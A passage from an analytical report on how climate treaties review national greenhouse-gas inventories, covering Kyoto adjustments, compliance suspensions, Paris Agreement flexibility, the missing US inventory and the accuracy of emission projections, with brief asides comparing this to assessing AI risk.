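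A stronger test would compare reviewed inventories with similar ones that were not reviewed. Such a comparison is possible for 2023, when budget limits meant the secretariat organised only 10 individual reviews. Researchers could check whether the countries not reviewed that year later made fewer corrections or documented their inventories less thoroughly. They would have to account for how the secretariat chose the ten countries, which included all six that had no review in 2022.

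Pulles proposed making reviews cheaper by having reviewers ignore any problem that changed the national total by less than a half or a third of the uncertainty range. This would apply only if the country named the sources of its activity data, the automatic checks found nothing serious, and the emission factors were in line with the IPCC's defaults. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes ± 5 per cent, even the stricter version would exempt some errors of more than 1.5 million tonnes. Random errors of that size would partly cancel out, but a government that knew the threshold could make several errors just below it, all in its favour.

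Small errors also matter when a country is close to its target. A target of 100 million tonnes is met at 99.9 and missed at 100.1, however uncertain the figures are. Pulles acknowledges this but notes that no country was that close to its target in the Kyoto Protocol's first period. Under Kyoto, reviewers' findings could also lead to adjusting a faulty estimate.

### Reviews under the Paris Agreement

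Under the Paris Agreement, reviewers examine a country's biennial transparency report, which includes its inventory, its progress towards its target and, for developed countries, the support they give to others. The reviews are supposed to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty, according to a UN statement carried by EnviroNews Nigeria (2025).

The latest figures in an inventory normally have to be no more than two years old when it is submitted, but a developing country that needs flexibility can use figures that are three years old. If its latest figures are four years old, reviewers recommend that it move to three but are not supposed to encourage it to aim for two.

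Reviewers also help developing countries identify what they need to improve their reporting. A missing table might be an oversight, which a recommendation can fix, or the country might have nobody trained to fill it in. Lead reviewers found that teams had made this distinction inconsistently, and in 2026 they agreed on guidance for drawing up a short list of priority needs together with the government.

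Teams had also differed in how they assessed progress towards targets, according to UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026). Reviewers could apply a single formula under the Kyoto Protocol, but they no longer can because countries now express their targets in many forms. To keep reviews consistent, the secretariat set up "knowledge hubs" that advise teams on difficult points. Bubniene and Payo's *Information on and analysis of issues raised by the TERTs* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the hubs had answered 270 requests from reviews of 32 parties, about eight per review.

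The number of reviews rose quickly in 2026:

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First reports submitted | 130 | 140 |
| Expert reviews | 50 | 112 |
| Parties in multilateral consideration | 12 | 80 |

In the last stage, multilateral consideration, other governments can question a country about its progress. The March figures come from the UNFCCC's *8th Informal Forum of the Consultative Group of Experts* (2026). The November figures come from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of 19 November for the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. The parties never adopted the draft, so its counts lack their formal endorsement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, attribute the failure mainly to a dispute over whether to mention a transition away from fossil fuels, which gives no reason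 to doubt the counts.

On these figures, 28 first reports were still waiting for a review in November, and the second reports are due on 31 December 2026. The secretariat has tried to save time and money by reviewing several countries together. In Kigali in May 2026, it held the first group review of least developed countries, covering Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda. National experts attended in person and had three days of training on the reporting software. According to Jean's *Acquired experience and lessons learned from 2024 and 2025 reviews*, the secretariat now also gives priority to reviewers from the same region as the country under review, to reduce travel.

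### Automatic checks and the trial of AI

Annex I parties still submit an inventory every year, but a full transparency report is due only every second year. In the years between, the secretariat runs a simplified review, which consists of automatic checks on the reporting tables. It sends a draft to the government within six weeks of the submission, the government has four weeks to comment, and the secretariat publishes the result within another four. A later expert team follows up the findings.

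The first full cycle, in 2025, covered 41 parties and produced 7,712 findings, an average of 188 each. Torres (2025), in *Simplified review procedures for NIRs*, a presentation by a member of the secretariat, breaks them down by type:

| Check | What counts as a finding | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Notation keys | A change since the previous submission | 3,250 |
| Time series | An unusual jump from one year to the next | 1,628 |
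| Completeness | An entry of "not estimated", or a missing gas or sector | 1,210 |
| Recalculations | A revision of more than 2 per cent in a category, if large enough to matter nationally | 724 |
| Emission factors | A value outside the range for Annex I parties | 402 |
| Key categories | A category that was not key before | 385 |
| Fuel emissions | A gap of over 5 per cent between two methods | 113 |

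The time-series check uses a z-score, which measures how far a value is from the average in standard deviations:

z = (this year's change − average yearly change) ÷ standard deviation of yearly changes

If emissions from a category rise by an average of 2,000 tonnes a year, with a standard deviation of 3,000, a jump of 14,000 has a z-score of 4. The program reports any z-score above 3 or below −3. The check on fuel emissions compares an estimate based on the country's total fuel supply with the total emissions from the sectors that burn the fuel.

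Many of the findings were trivial. One country had 576 findings because cells that used to contain "NO" (not occurring) were now blank, and two others had 498 and 470 for the same reason. These three countries' blank cells accounted for a fifth of all the findings. Torres (2026), in *Assessing procedures and approaches for simplified reviews*, suggests that the new reporting software may have caused the blanks. Governments complained about the number of such findings, and Torres proposed ignoring these changes or reporting them as a single finding. Even so, 94 per cent of the 33 governments that answered a survey were satisfied or very satisfied with the process.

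For 2027, Torres proposed limiting the time-series check to the latest three years, and the lead reviewers settled on five. The five-year limit will shorten the reports, but the check will no longer catch an error that a recalculation introduces into the figures for the 1990s.

Automatic checks can find unusual numbers more easily than weak arguments. The secretariat had planned to test whether countries used higher tiers for their key categories, but the tables did not contain enough detail. The explanations are in the national inventory documents, and the secretariat had no money for experts to read these within the deadlines. It tried using AI instead, but the AI gave wrong answers to specific questions and checking its work would have taken a great deal of staff time, so the 2025 reviews did not use it. AI models have improved so much since those trials, which took place by September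 2025, that the results are a poor guide to what AI could do in 2027. In May 2026 the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to keep testing AI tools if it could find the resources.

### Too few reviewers

A shortage of money was already limiting reviews before the Paris system began. For 2022 and 2023 together, the secretariat's core budget covered 44 individual reviews, about half the number of inventories it would receive. The secretariat managed 38 reviews in 2022 and 10 in 2023, so every Annex I party had at least one review in two years instead of one each year.

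Pulles warned in 2016 that the Paris Agreement would roughly double the workload, since about four times as many countries would need a review half as often. Hanle and colleagues forecast the workload in more detail in 2019. If every country submitted its first report in 2024, the system would need about three times as many experts as in 2017–2018 and around 98 review officers, compared with the secretariat's existing staff of about 25.

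Hanle and colleagues mainly proposed recruiting and paying more reviewers. Intergovernmental organisations, recognised observer organisations and individuals could nominate candidates, as well as governments. Candidates would have to show technical qualifications, pass the examinations and agree to do a minimum number of reviews. Reviewers would be paid only if they finished the whole job, including the report, and active reviewers would receive a formal certificate. Hanle and colleagues estimated the added cost at about $4 million a year. Some countries could contribute money instead of experts.

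They also recommended:

- shorter, standardised reports and firm deadlines
- practice reviews as part of the training
- one searchable tool for earlier findings
- trial runs of the new rules
- joint meetings of experts from the different kinds of review
- early submission by countries that could manage it.

The secretariat has since moved in this direction by holding a joint meeting of lead reviewers in 2023, testing the simplified procedure on Australia's inventory that year and building a database of issues from past reviews. The feared rush in 2024 did not happen, partly because many countries submitted late. Recruitment has changed less. The Paris training courses are online and open to anyone, but candidates need their government's nomination to take the examinations, according to the Transparency Partnership's *Training programme for technical experts*. In May 2026 the lead reviewers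 were still asking governments to pay for their experts' participation and release them from their normal work for the whole review.

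## When a state reports badly, lacks the capacity or stops reporting

Under the Paris Agreement, an expert review ends in recommendations, and the government's figure stands even if the government ignores them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could replace an Annex I party's figure with their own if the party left out a source or estimated it by a method that broke the guidelines. The rules made this replacement, called an adjustment, deliberately unfavourable to the country.

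### Kyoto's adjustments

UNFCCC's *Good practice guidance and adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2005) sets out the procedure for adjusting estimates. Reviewers had 25 weeks from the inventory's due date to send a list of problems to the government, which then had six weeks to reply or supply a better estimate. If a problem remained, the reviewers had eight weeks to calculate an adjustment, and the government had four more to accept or reject it, so the whole process could take 43 weeks. Poor documentation alone could start the process, because reviewers cannot check an unexplained estimate.

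The rules told reviewers not to spend time hunting for national data. Their first choice was the IPCC's Tier 1 method. If that was impossible, they could extend the country's earlier estimates, either directly or in line with a related statistic such as economic output. After that came an estimate from a related gas or source in the same inventory and, as the last of the standard methods, an average from similar countries. They then applied a safety margin, the conservativeness factor:

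adjusted estimate = M × CF

M is the reviewers' replacement value, and CF is the conservativeness factor, which depends on the year and on how uncertain the value is.

| Uncertainty of the value | CF for emissions in the base year | CF for emissions in 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
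| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

Suppose a country with a million dairy cows reports an emission factor of 90 kilograms of methane per cow for 2008 but cannot document it. Reviewers accept the number of cows and replace only the emission factor. If the default is 100 kilograms with an uncertainty of ±40 per cent, they add a safety margin of 12 per cent, which makes the adjusted factor 112 kilograms. The country's methane from dairy cows rises from 90,000 to 112,000 tonnes. The default accounts for 10,000 tonnes of the increase and the safety margin for the other 12,000.

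For the base year, the margin lowers the estimate instead of raising it, because higher emissions in 1990 gave a country a larger allowance. If the same country had claimed 110 kilograms per cow for a million cows in 1990, reviewers would have used 100 × 0.89 = 89 kilograms and cut the estimate by 21,000 tonnes. For a country with a Kyoto percentage of 92, each tonne removed from 1990 reduced the five-year allowance by 5 × 0.92 = 4.6 tonnes. The cut was permanent once the allowance was fixed, but a country could replace an adjusted figure for 2008 or later with a better estimate of its own, up to and including when it submitted its inventory for 2012.

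An adjustment could never help the country. If it had reported 115 kilograms per cow for 2008, reviewers would have kept that figure, because replacing it with 112 would have lowered the country's estimated emissions.

The margin was moderate, however. The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of a lopsided probability curve, the log-normal distribution. A short formula reproduces the right-hand column of the table to within rounding:

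CF = (1 + U)^0.344

U is a representative uncertainty for each row, such as 0.4 for the third. The exponent is 0.674 ÷ 1.96, the ratio of the distances from the middle of a normal curve to its 75th and 97.5th percentiles. If the uncertainty range is right, the true emission has a one in four chance of being higher than the adjusted figure. A government that knew its cows emitted 130 kilograms each would benefit from documenting nothing and accepting the adjusted figure of 112. Reviewers could depart from the table if they thought the result was too generous, but they would first have to suspect that the country's cows were unusual.

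The factors also changed with estimates of uncertainty. For Kyoto's second period, the UNFCCC secretariat proposed in 2014 to raise the factor from 1.12 to 1.21 for a complete estimate of methane from cattle digestion.

Adjustments worked only because reviewers had a credible value for M. The IPCC's defaults for cattle come from measurements of animals. States could assign an unfavourable AI risk estimate to a government that reported badly, but they would first have to agree on a starting value, and they have no comparable measurements to base it on.

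### Suspension from emissions trading

If a government rejected an adjustment, the dispute went to the protocol's Compliance Committee. The committee's enforcement branch also heard cases where reviewers found a country's whole system for estimating emissions inadequate. It could suspend such a country from emissions trading, through which countries that emitted less than their limits sold spare allowances to others.

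Greece was the first country the enforcement branch suspended. According to documents in a UNFCCC report (2008), reviewers had found three unresolved problems with the Greek system: the maintenance of its institutions and procedures, the technical competence of its staff, and their ability to deliver on time. The Compliance Committee received the case on 31 December 2007, and on 22 January 2008 nine members of the branch voted unanimously to proceed. They invited four experts to advise them, two of whom had served on the team whose findings were in dispute. The branch adopted a preliminary finding against Greece on 6 March and confirmed it on 17 April, in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final decision* (2008).

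Greece had submitted its latest inventory on time two days earlier. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee replied that submitting on time did not in itself show that the national system met the guidelines. Greece lost its eligibility to trade and had three months to submit a plan to fix the system. It submitted one on 17 July, asked for the suspension to end on 27 October, and regained its eligibility on 13 November, about seven months after losing it.

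Ukraine's case followed the same course three years later. The branch made a preliminary finding of non-compliance on 25 August 2011 and confirmed it on 12 October in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final decision* (2011). According to IISD, a research institute that covers the negotiations, Ukraine had also failed to meet the guidelines for national systems and for reporting. The Climate Litigation Database records that Ukraine submitted a plan in December and an update in February, and that the branch restored its eligibility on 9 March 2012.

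Ukraine's Kyoto limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, but its industry had shrunk so much that by 2010 it emitted 57 per cent less, according to the UNFCCC's current figures. The suspension kept it out of the market where it could have tried to sell the surplus of more than 500 million tonnes a year. Bulgaria, which the branch suspended in June 2010, also recovered its eligibility after seven months, according to Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011). These recoveries were quick for reforms of public administration. The cases cannot show whether governments acted because they had lost trading rights or because they were embarrassed.

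Kazakhstan was slower to recover. The branch confirmed a finding against it on 26 June 2019. The review that preceded the finding had also led to a dispute over whether to adjust Kazakhstan's emissions from coking coal for 2013 to 2015. In November 2020 the branch made a second preliminary finding. Kazakhstan did not use its right to reply by 11 December, and the branch confirmed the finding in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final decision* (2021). By then little trading remained in the Kyoto market, so losing access to it was a much weaker threat than it had been for Ukraine.

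### A verdict without an error range

The Greek and Ukrainian cases concerned institutions, and the branch did not have to decide how wrong the emission figures were. The committee judged whether a country had met its Kyoto target by comparing the country's reported emissions with the allowances it held, without considering the uncertainty of the figures.

Suppose a country has an allowance of 460 million tonnes over five years, and the uncertainty in comparing its 1990 and later figures is ± 2 per cent, or about 9 million tonnes, after errors common to both have cancelled. It complies if it reports 458 million tonnes and fails if it reports 462 million, although in either case there is about a one in three chance that its true emissions were on the other side of the limit. If it failed and did not buy allowances to cover the gap, it would lose 1.3 times the excess, or 2.6 million tonnes,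 from its allowance for the next period.

The parties could have taken the range into account, but each way of doing so has a drawback. If countries had to be 95 per cent certain of meeting their targets, this one could report no more than about 452 million tonnes, and countries with poor data would have to make deeper cuts than countries with good data. If countries failed only when they were almost certainly over their targets, this one could report up to about 468 million tonnes, and a wider range would let it report even more.

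Under either rule, governments would gain by changing their stated uncertainty, much of which rests on the judgement of experts they choose. Ignoring the range treats countries near the limit arbitrarily, but it removes that incentive. Adjustments used uncertainty in a limited way that was harder to abuse, because the factors came from an agreed table rather than from the country under review.

### The Paris committee

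The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee too, but Article 15 requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It cannot replace a country's reported figure or suspend a country from anything. Under the rules the parties adopted in Katowice in 2018, the committee opens a case on its own initiative when a country fails to submit a mandatory report. It can then talk to the government, help it find funding, recommend an action plan and issue a finding of fact.

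The committee has less freedom when a country submits a faulty report. It can take up only "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between the report and the reporting rules, must rely on the recommendations in the final expert review, and needs the country's consent. Under that consent requirement, Greece could have refused to have its case heard.

The word "persistent" makes the rule hard to apply in 2026. Most developing countries have submitted only one transparency report, and the second is not due until 31 December, so reviewers cannot yet say whether a fault in the first has continued. The threshold is also hard to set. If two repeated recommendations were enough, most of the committee's cases would involve countries that are short of staff. If a major fault had to recur in three reports, a country could misreport for at least four years before the committee asked for its consent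 to discuss the fault.

### Two sets of duties before Paris

Many faulty reports come from governments that lack the means to do better. For its first three decades, the climate convention therefore required much less of developing countries. In 2010, 41 Annex I parties had to submit an inventory every year for expert review. The other 153 parties could report less often and cover fewer gases, and nobody reviewed their inventories.

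In *Climate Change* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, compared the inventories of seven large emitters in Annex I with those of seven outside it. Together, the 14 countries produced about two-thirds of the world's emissions in 2005, leaving out land use and forestry. The seven Annex I countries (the United States, Russia, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) had high-quality inventories that readers could generally compare with one another. Most of the inventories from the other seven (Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Korea) were out of date and of lower quality.

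For the Annex I countries, GAO relied on what the UN's expert reviewers had written. The other countries had no reviews, so GAO's own staff checked, for example, whether an inventory covered all the main gases, all sectors and several years. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the other countries' inventories were older and less complete, but weaker evidence about accuracy, which neither method tested directly.

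The 15 experts whom GAO interviewed attributed poor reporting to missing data, scientific uncertainty, weak incentives and the looser guidelines for countries outside Annex I. The last two would have hindered reporting even in a rich country. South Korea was not poor by 2010, and GAO noted that some countries outside Annex I had overtaken some Annex I countries in income per person. The Annex I list dated from 1992, and countries' reporting duties had not changed as their economies grew.

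Emissions had also shifted towards countries outside Annex I, which had weaker reporting duties. In 1992, the Annex I countries emitted 13.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy and the rest of the world 7.6 billion. By 2008, the rest of the world emitted 15.5 billion tonnes, more than half of the total, and the Annex I countries 14.9 billion. The experts thought the system was generally good enough to monitor the agreements then in force, which set binding targets only for Annex I countries, but perhaps not a future agreement that covered everyone. Some said the dispute over who should cut emissions was a bigger obstacle than the quality of the inventories.

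### Flexibility under the Paris Agreement

The Paris rules replaced the two sets of duties with a single set, from which a developing country can claim specific exemptions. A slide presentation from a partnership of governments, PATPA's *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026), lists those for inventories. Besides the shorter time series, fewer gases and older data already described, a country may:

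- use a lower threshold when it identifies key categories
- discuss uncertainty in words, without calculating a range
- treat a plan for quality control as encouraged, not required.

The first of these, which lets a country that claims flexibility lower the threshold from 95 to 85 per cent, can save a good deal of work. In the invented country whose key categories were coal power, road transport, forest, cattle, landfill and nitric acid, the lower threshold would take cattle and landfill off the list of key categories. The compiler could then keep Tier 1 methods for both without justifying the choice. But default factors are least reliable for methane from cattle and landfill, so the exemption saves effort on some of the estimates that most need it.

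Describing uncertainty in words rather than numbers has a similar drawback. If a compiler writes that the livestock census is poor, readers get a useful warning, but they still cannot tell whether a 5 per cent fall in the country's emissions is larger than the likely error.

A country that uses exemptions has to name the provisions, describe the lack of capacity that makes them necessary and estimate when it will no longer need them. A summary table in the reporting software collects these statements. Since reviewers cannot question whether the country needs an exemption, the main pressure to improve comes from its own published timetable.

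Use of the exemptions seems to be common. At a PATPA workshop in Bangkok in February 2026, most of the participating countries had used at least one of the inventory exemptions in their first report, and two had used the exemption for estimating the effects of climate policies. Countries that attend a workshop on flexibility are more likely than others to have used it, so the overall share may be lower.

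By 5 June 2026, 91 developing countries had submitted a first report, according to the UNFCCC. They included 27 least developed countries and small island states, which may report when they choose. More than 20 countries described each of the following obstacles:

- A handful of trained people do most of the work, and their knowledge goes with them when they leave.
- Foreign consultants compile the inventory or model future emissions.
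- Staff struggle with rules and software that are mainly in English.
- Money comes project by project, often late, from the Global Environment Facility, the fund that pays for much of the reporting.

Small island states added that the software suits large emitters better than small ones. One country said that states need guidance and support to use even the exemptions, and that without this help the exemptions could hinder reporting.

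The UNFCCC report relies on what governments wrote, and governments that want more funding have a reason to emphasise their difficulties. But their complaints are specific and consistent with one another. If a project pays a consultant to produce one report and then ends, the ministry has a finished inventory but nobody who can prepare the next one two years later. More than 20 countries said that preparing the first report had helped them identify the skills and staff they lacked.

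### The missing American inventory

Funding and exemptions will not help when a government can report but chooses not to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had produced an inventory every year since 1997. It continued after the first Trump administration announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, because the duty to report came from the convention. In April 2025 the agency missed the deadline for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* (2025).

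EPA staff had already finished the inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act and published it that spring. It covered 1990 to 2023 and showed that gross emissions, which leave out the carbon that land absorbs, had fallen by about 17 per cent since 2005 and 5 per cent since 1990.

In April 2026, when the next U.S. inventory was due, the EPA appeared not to have started it, according to a blog post by a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (Lyon, 2026, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas*). If so, a records request could not have obtained it. By 7 August, the UNFCCC had received inventories from all 43 Annex I parties except the United States, though Russia's was ten weeks late.

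The gap distorts the combined figures. The 31.0 per cent fall in Annex I emissions since 1990, excluding land use, leaves out the United States, the group's largest emitter. In the last inventory the US government published, gross emissions in 2022 were about 6.3 billion tonnes. Combined with the percentages CBS News reports, that figure implies about 6.5 billion tonnes in 1990 and 6.2 billion in 2023.

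| Emissions without land use (billion tonnes CO₂-equivalent) | 1990 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I parties that reported in 2026 | 12.82 | 8.89 | −31% |
| United States, from its earlier inventories | 6.5 | 6.2 | −5% |
| Together | 19.3 | 15.1 | −22% |

A reader who took the official total at face value would overstate the developed countries' progress by about nine percentage points.

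### Leaving the convention and the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to leave the convention, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. The memorandum followed a review of treaties and organisations that he had ordered in February 2025, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* (2026).

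The memorandum did not end American membership, because a party leaves the convention one year after notifying the UN Secretary-General. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the official notice to the other parties, says that the United States gave notification on 27 February 2026 and that its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention and still owes an inventory under it, although it left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. Its duty to report under the convention will end about seven weeks before the next inventory is due on 15 April 2027.

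American law is less clear on whether a president can withdraw from the convention without the Senate. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the Senate approved the treaty in 1992 by 92 votes to 0, and that the constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, says that practice and mainstream legal opinion allow the president to act without the Senate. Michael Gerrard, who directs a climate law centre at Columbia University, calls it an open question. Lawyers also disagree about whether the 1992 vote would allow a later president to rejoin. If it did, membership would resume 90 days after the UN received the paperwork.

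The IPCC has no procedure for leaving because it is not a treaty. A government just stops taking part, as the United States had already begun to do in 2025, when it missed two plenary meetings and paid nothing. The United States had given about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. It had also provided about 22 per cent of the convention secretariat's core budget, which helps pay for expert reviews. The UN envoy Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the shortfall in that budget.

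None of the climate regime's sanctions applied to the United States. Only countries with Kyoto targets faced adjustments and suspension from emissions trading, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement's committee has no authority over a country that has left the agreement. The convention obliges its members to report but sets no penalty if they don't.

### What outsiders could rebuild

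Researchers at the University of Maryland produced a substitute inventory for 1990 to 2024, using the data and methods behind the EPA's earlier ones. Lyon reports that they estimated emissions at about 5.3 billion tonnes in 2024, 0.2 per cent more than in 2023 and 3.8 per cent less than in 1990. The total is probably net of the carbon that American land absorbs, since the official gross figure for 2022 was a billion tonnes higher. If so, the 3.8 per cent fall is not comparable with the 5 per cent fall in gross emissions in the 2025 inventory.

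The researchers could do this because the IPCC's methods are public and the EPA had documented how it applied them. They did not have to invent a method that other countries might reject, and anyone can compare their results with three decades of official figures. If the EPA had used an unpublished model, the series would have ended when the agency stopped reporting.

They still depended on the government for data. Robbie Andrew, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can get close to the official estimates of carbon dioxide as long as the US Energy Information Administration keeps publishing detailed energy statistics. Continued publication is not guaranteed. Andrew considers the other gases, farming and land use "far more difficult" to estimate. Estimating a country's AI risk from outside would probably be closer to these harder cases, because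 developers hold most of the evidence on their models and no statistical agency collects it.

The Maryland inventory also lacks a government's authority. International reviewers examine only what a party submits, so they will not question the researchers about their cattle factors or recommend a higher tier. No government has to defend the result or measure its promises against it.

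## How the climate regime treats forecasts and baselines

An inventory estimates past emissions. The University of Maryland could rebuild the missing American inventory because those emissions had left records of fuel sold and cattle kept. Governments also report forecasts, which can be checked against later events, and counterfactuals, which describe what emissions would have been if something had gone differently. Counterfactuals can't be tested directly because nobody can observe them.

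Denmark's 2010 emissions illustrate all three. The Danish government projected them in 2005, and the European Environment Agency's *Projections in hindsight* (2015) compared that projection with the inventory. The projection was 18 per cent too high.

| Kind of quantity | Danish example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Past flow | Emissions in 2010, in the inventory | Fuel statistics, measurements of the air |
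| Forecast | The projection for 2010 made in 2005 | The inventory for 2010 |
| Counterfactual | Emissions in 2010 if Denmark had had no climate policies | Indirect evidence only, such as similar places without the policies |

A baseline, or reference level, is usually an estimate of what emissions would be without a policy or project. The difference between it and the inventory figure counts as the reduction.

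### Three projections and few rules for making them

Under the Paris rules, each party must report a "with measures" projection, which includes the policies it has already adopted or put into effect. It may add a "with additional measures" projection, which also includes planned policies, and a "without measures" projection, which leaves out every policy since a chosen starting year. The European Environment Agency's *Total net greenhouse gas emission trends and projections in Europe* (2025) shows that the European Union's net emissions in 2030 would be 47 per cent below the 1990 level with current measures and 54 per cent below it with planned ones. Governments expect their planned policies to achieve the additional reduction of seven percentage points.

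The first two projections are conditional forecasts. If the government adopts a further policy, the condition no longer holds and the old projection becomes a counterfactual. A "without measures" projection is a counterfactual from the start for any country that has a climate policy. European governments have added some confusion by using "baseline" and "business as usual" for projections both with and without existing measures.

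The rules require projections to start from the last year of the inventory. To find the earliest year in which they may stop, a government takes the next multiple of five and adds 15, so a report whose inventory ends in 2024 must include projections to at least 2040. They must give results by sector and by gas, with and without land use. Developing countries that need flexibility are encouraged but not required to report projections, and may use a simpler method or a shorter period.

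The rules give much less guidance on calculating projections than on calculating inventories. For an inventory, a party must use the IPCC guidelines, report on uncertainty and justify its recalculations. For a projection, it "should" describe its models, its assumptions about such things as economic growth, any changes of method, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the result moves when an assumption changes. The rules set no default growth rates and no tiers of method. They don't require an error range or a comparison of the government's earlier projections with what happened. *Projections of greenhouse gas emissions and removals* (2021), a guide from the German development agency GIZ, covers four types of model: top-down, bottom-up, hybrid and accounting. Two governments can choose different types and both comply with the rules.

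A party's projections do not even have to be based on the inventory data in the same report. Some parties had used older inventory data, and the UNFCCC records that in May 2026 the lead reviewers agreed that the rules allow this. A party only has to present the two series together.

In the first round of reports, 53 parties had reported a "with measures" projection for 2030 by mid-April 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *Biennial transparency reports and national inventory reports* (2025). Of these, 33 had also reported a projection with additional planned measures, and 16 had reported one without measures. The secretariat counted the EU as a single party, which left 30 parties, and added up their projections. Emissions excluding land use came to 14.8 billion tonnes in 2030, or 8.0 per cent below 2020, and to 14.2 billion with the planned measures. The secretariat did not try to add up the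 "without measures" projections, which are the least observable of the three, because so few parties had made them and their methods and assumptions differed too much.

### Paragraph 93

Under paragraph 93 of the 2018 rules, projections indicate how policies may affect future emissions, but they "shall not be used to assess progress" towards a party's target unless the party has named a projection as its baseline. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes, has promised to emit no more than 80 million in 2030, and projects 79 million for that year. Reviewers cannot count the 79 million as progress and have to compare the country's actual emissions with the starting point it chose.

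Another paragraph of the same rules requires "projections of key indicators to determine progress", and some review teams could not see how the two provisions fitted together, especially for countries whose target is a cut below business as usual. The lead reviewers resolved this in May 2026 by deciding that the second provision only identifies which indicators a party must project. Projections still do not count as evidence of progress, but reviewers can compare actual inventory data against a projected baseline.

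The restriction is sensible, because a government could otherwise improve its apparent progress by assuming slower economic growth. But the exception allows a projection to serve as a baseline, a role in which events cannot test it. If emissions turn out lower than an ordinary forecast, either the forecast was wrong or the government did more than it had planned, whereas a country that emits less than its baseline gets credit for the difference, whatever caused it.

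Outside the review, governments use projections mainly to see whether they need to do more. In November 2025 an Australian government report projected that policies then in force would cut emissions by 48 per cent between 2005 and 2035, against a pledge of 62 to 70 per cent. *Australia projected to miss 2035 emissions target* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that the climate minister, Chris Bowen, called such a gap normal for a target a decade away and said the outlook improves as governments bring in new policies. If Australia does close the gap, emissions will have fallen much further than projected, but the projection will still have been useful for showing that existing policies were not enough.

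### How accurate national projections have been

The European Environment Agency study is the most direct test of national projections discussed here. EU members had to project their 2010 emissions in four rounds, in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011. The 2011 round still counted as a projection because the 2010 inventory did not appear until 2012. The agency compared each "with measures" projection, excluding land use, to the 2010 figure in the inventories that governments submitted in 2014. Positive numbers in the table mean the projection was too high.

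| Error in projections for 2010 | 2005 round | 2007 round | 2009 round | 2011 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting states | 5.5% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Denmark | 18% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Germany | none submitted | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lithuania | 19% | 59% | 55% | 14% |
| Romania | not yet a member | 66% | 58% | 63% |
| Spain | none submitted | 27% | 15% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | −1% | 3% | −1% | −4% |

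The combined figures make the typical government's projections look more accurate than they were, because Germany and Britain emit a great deal and their projections were nearly right. In the 2009 round, only a year before the target year, the median error among the 24 states that reported was between 9 and 10 per cent. Projections appear to get worse between 2005 and 2007 mostly because the group of reporting states changed. Only 13 of the 25 members submitted a projection in 2005, and the states added later included Bulgaria, France, Romania and Spain, whose projections were all too high. The small error in 2011 isn't much of an achievement, since governments had prepared those projections during 2010, the target year.

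The first projections from 24 of the 27 members were higher than the eventual figures, and the agency names the recession that began in 2008 as an important reason. Romania was still assuming an economy 17 per cent too large in 2011. Denmark had expected to burn more fossil fuel than it did. National totals could also hide larger errors. Slovakia's projections were too high for energy and too low for industry, and these errors partly cancelled out.

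Not all of this is forecasting error, because a "with measures" projection is supposed to ignore policies that don't exist yet. If a government projects 100 million tonnes, then passes a law that saves 5 million and emits 95 million, its projection was correct for the policies it assumed. The agency could not separate such cases from mistakes, because governments had said too little about which policies they had assumed and how much each would save. Recalculation makes the comparison even harder, since a projection made in 2005 started from an older inventory than the one the agency used to judge it. The inventory can also contain errors that the projection shares.

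EU members also had to project their emissions of four air pollutants for which they had legal ceilings in 2010. In some years, a third of members simply entered the ceiling as their projection, which made them appear to be exactly on course. The agency recommended that, as a target year approaches, officials rely less on projections alone and also compare the latest inventory with a path leading to the target.

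A rougher comparison is possible for 2020. EUbusiness (2015) reported that member states' projections implied a 24 per cent cut from 1990 with the measures then in place, and 25 per cent with planned ones. The actual cut was 31 per cent, according to the European Environment Agency's *Total greenhouse gas emission trends and projections in Europe*. Emissions were 69 per cent of the 1990 level, so the projection of 76 per cent with existing measures was about 10 per cent too high. The pandemic explains part of the gap, and Britain's departure from the EU may have changed which countries the figures cover. The two tests are weak evidence that governments always project too high, because they cover only two target years, each with a slump shortly before or during it.

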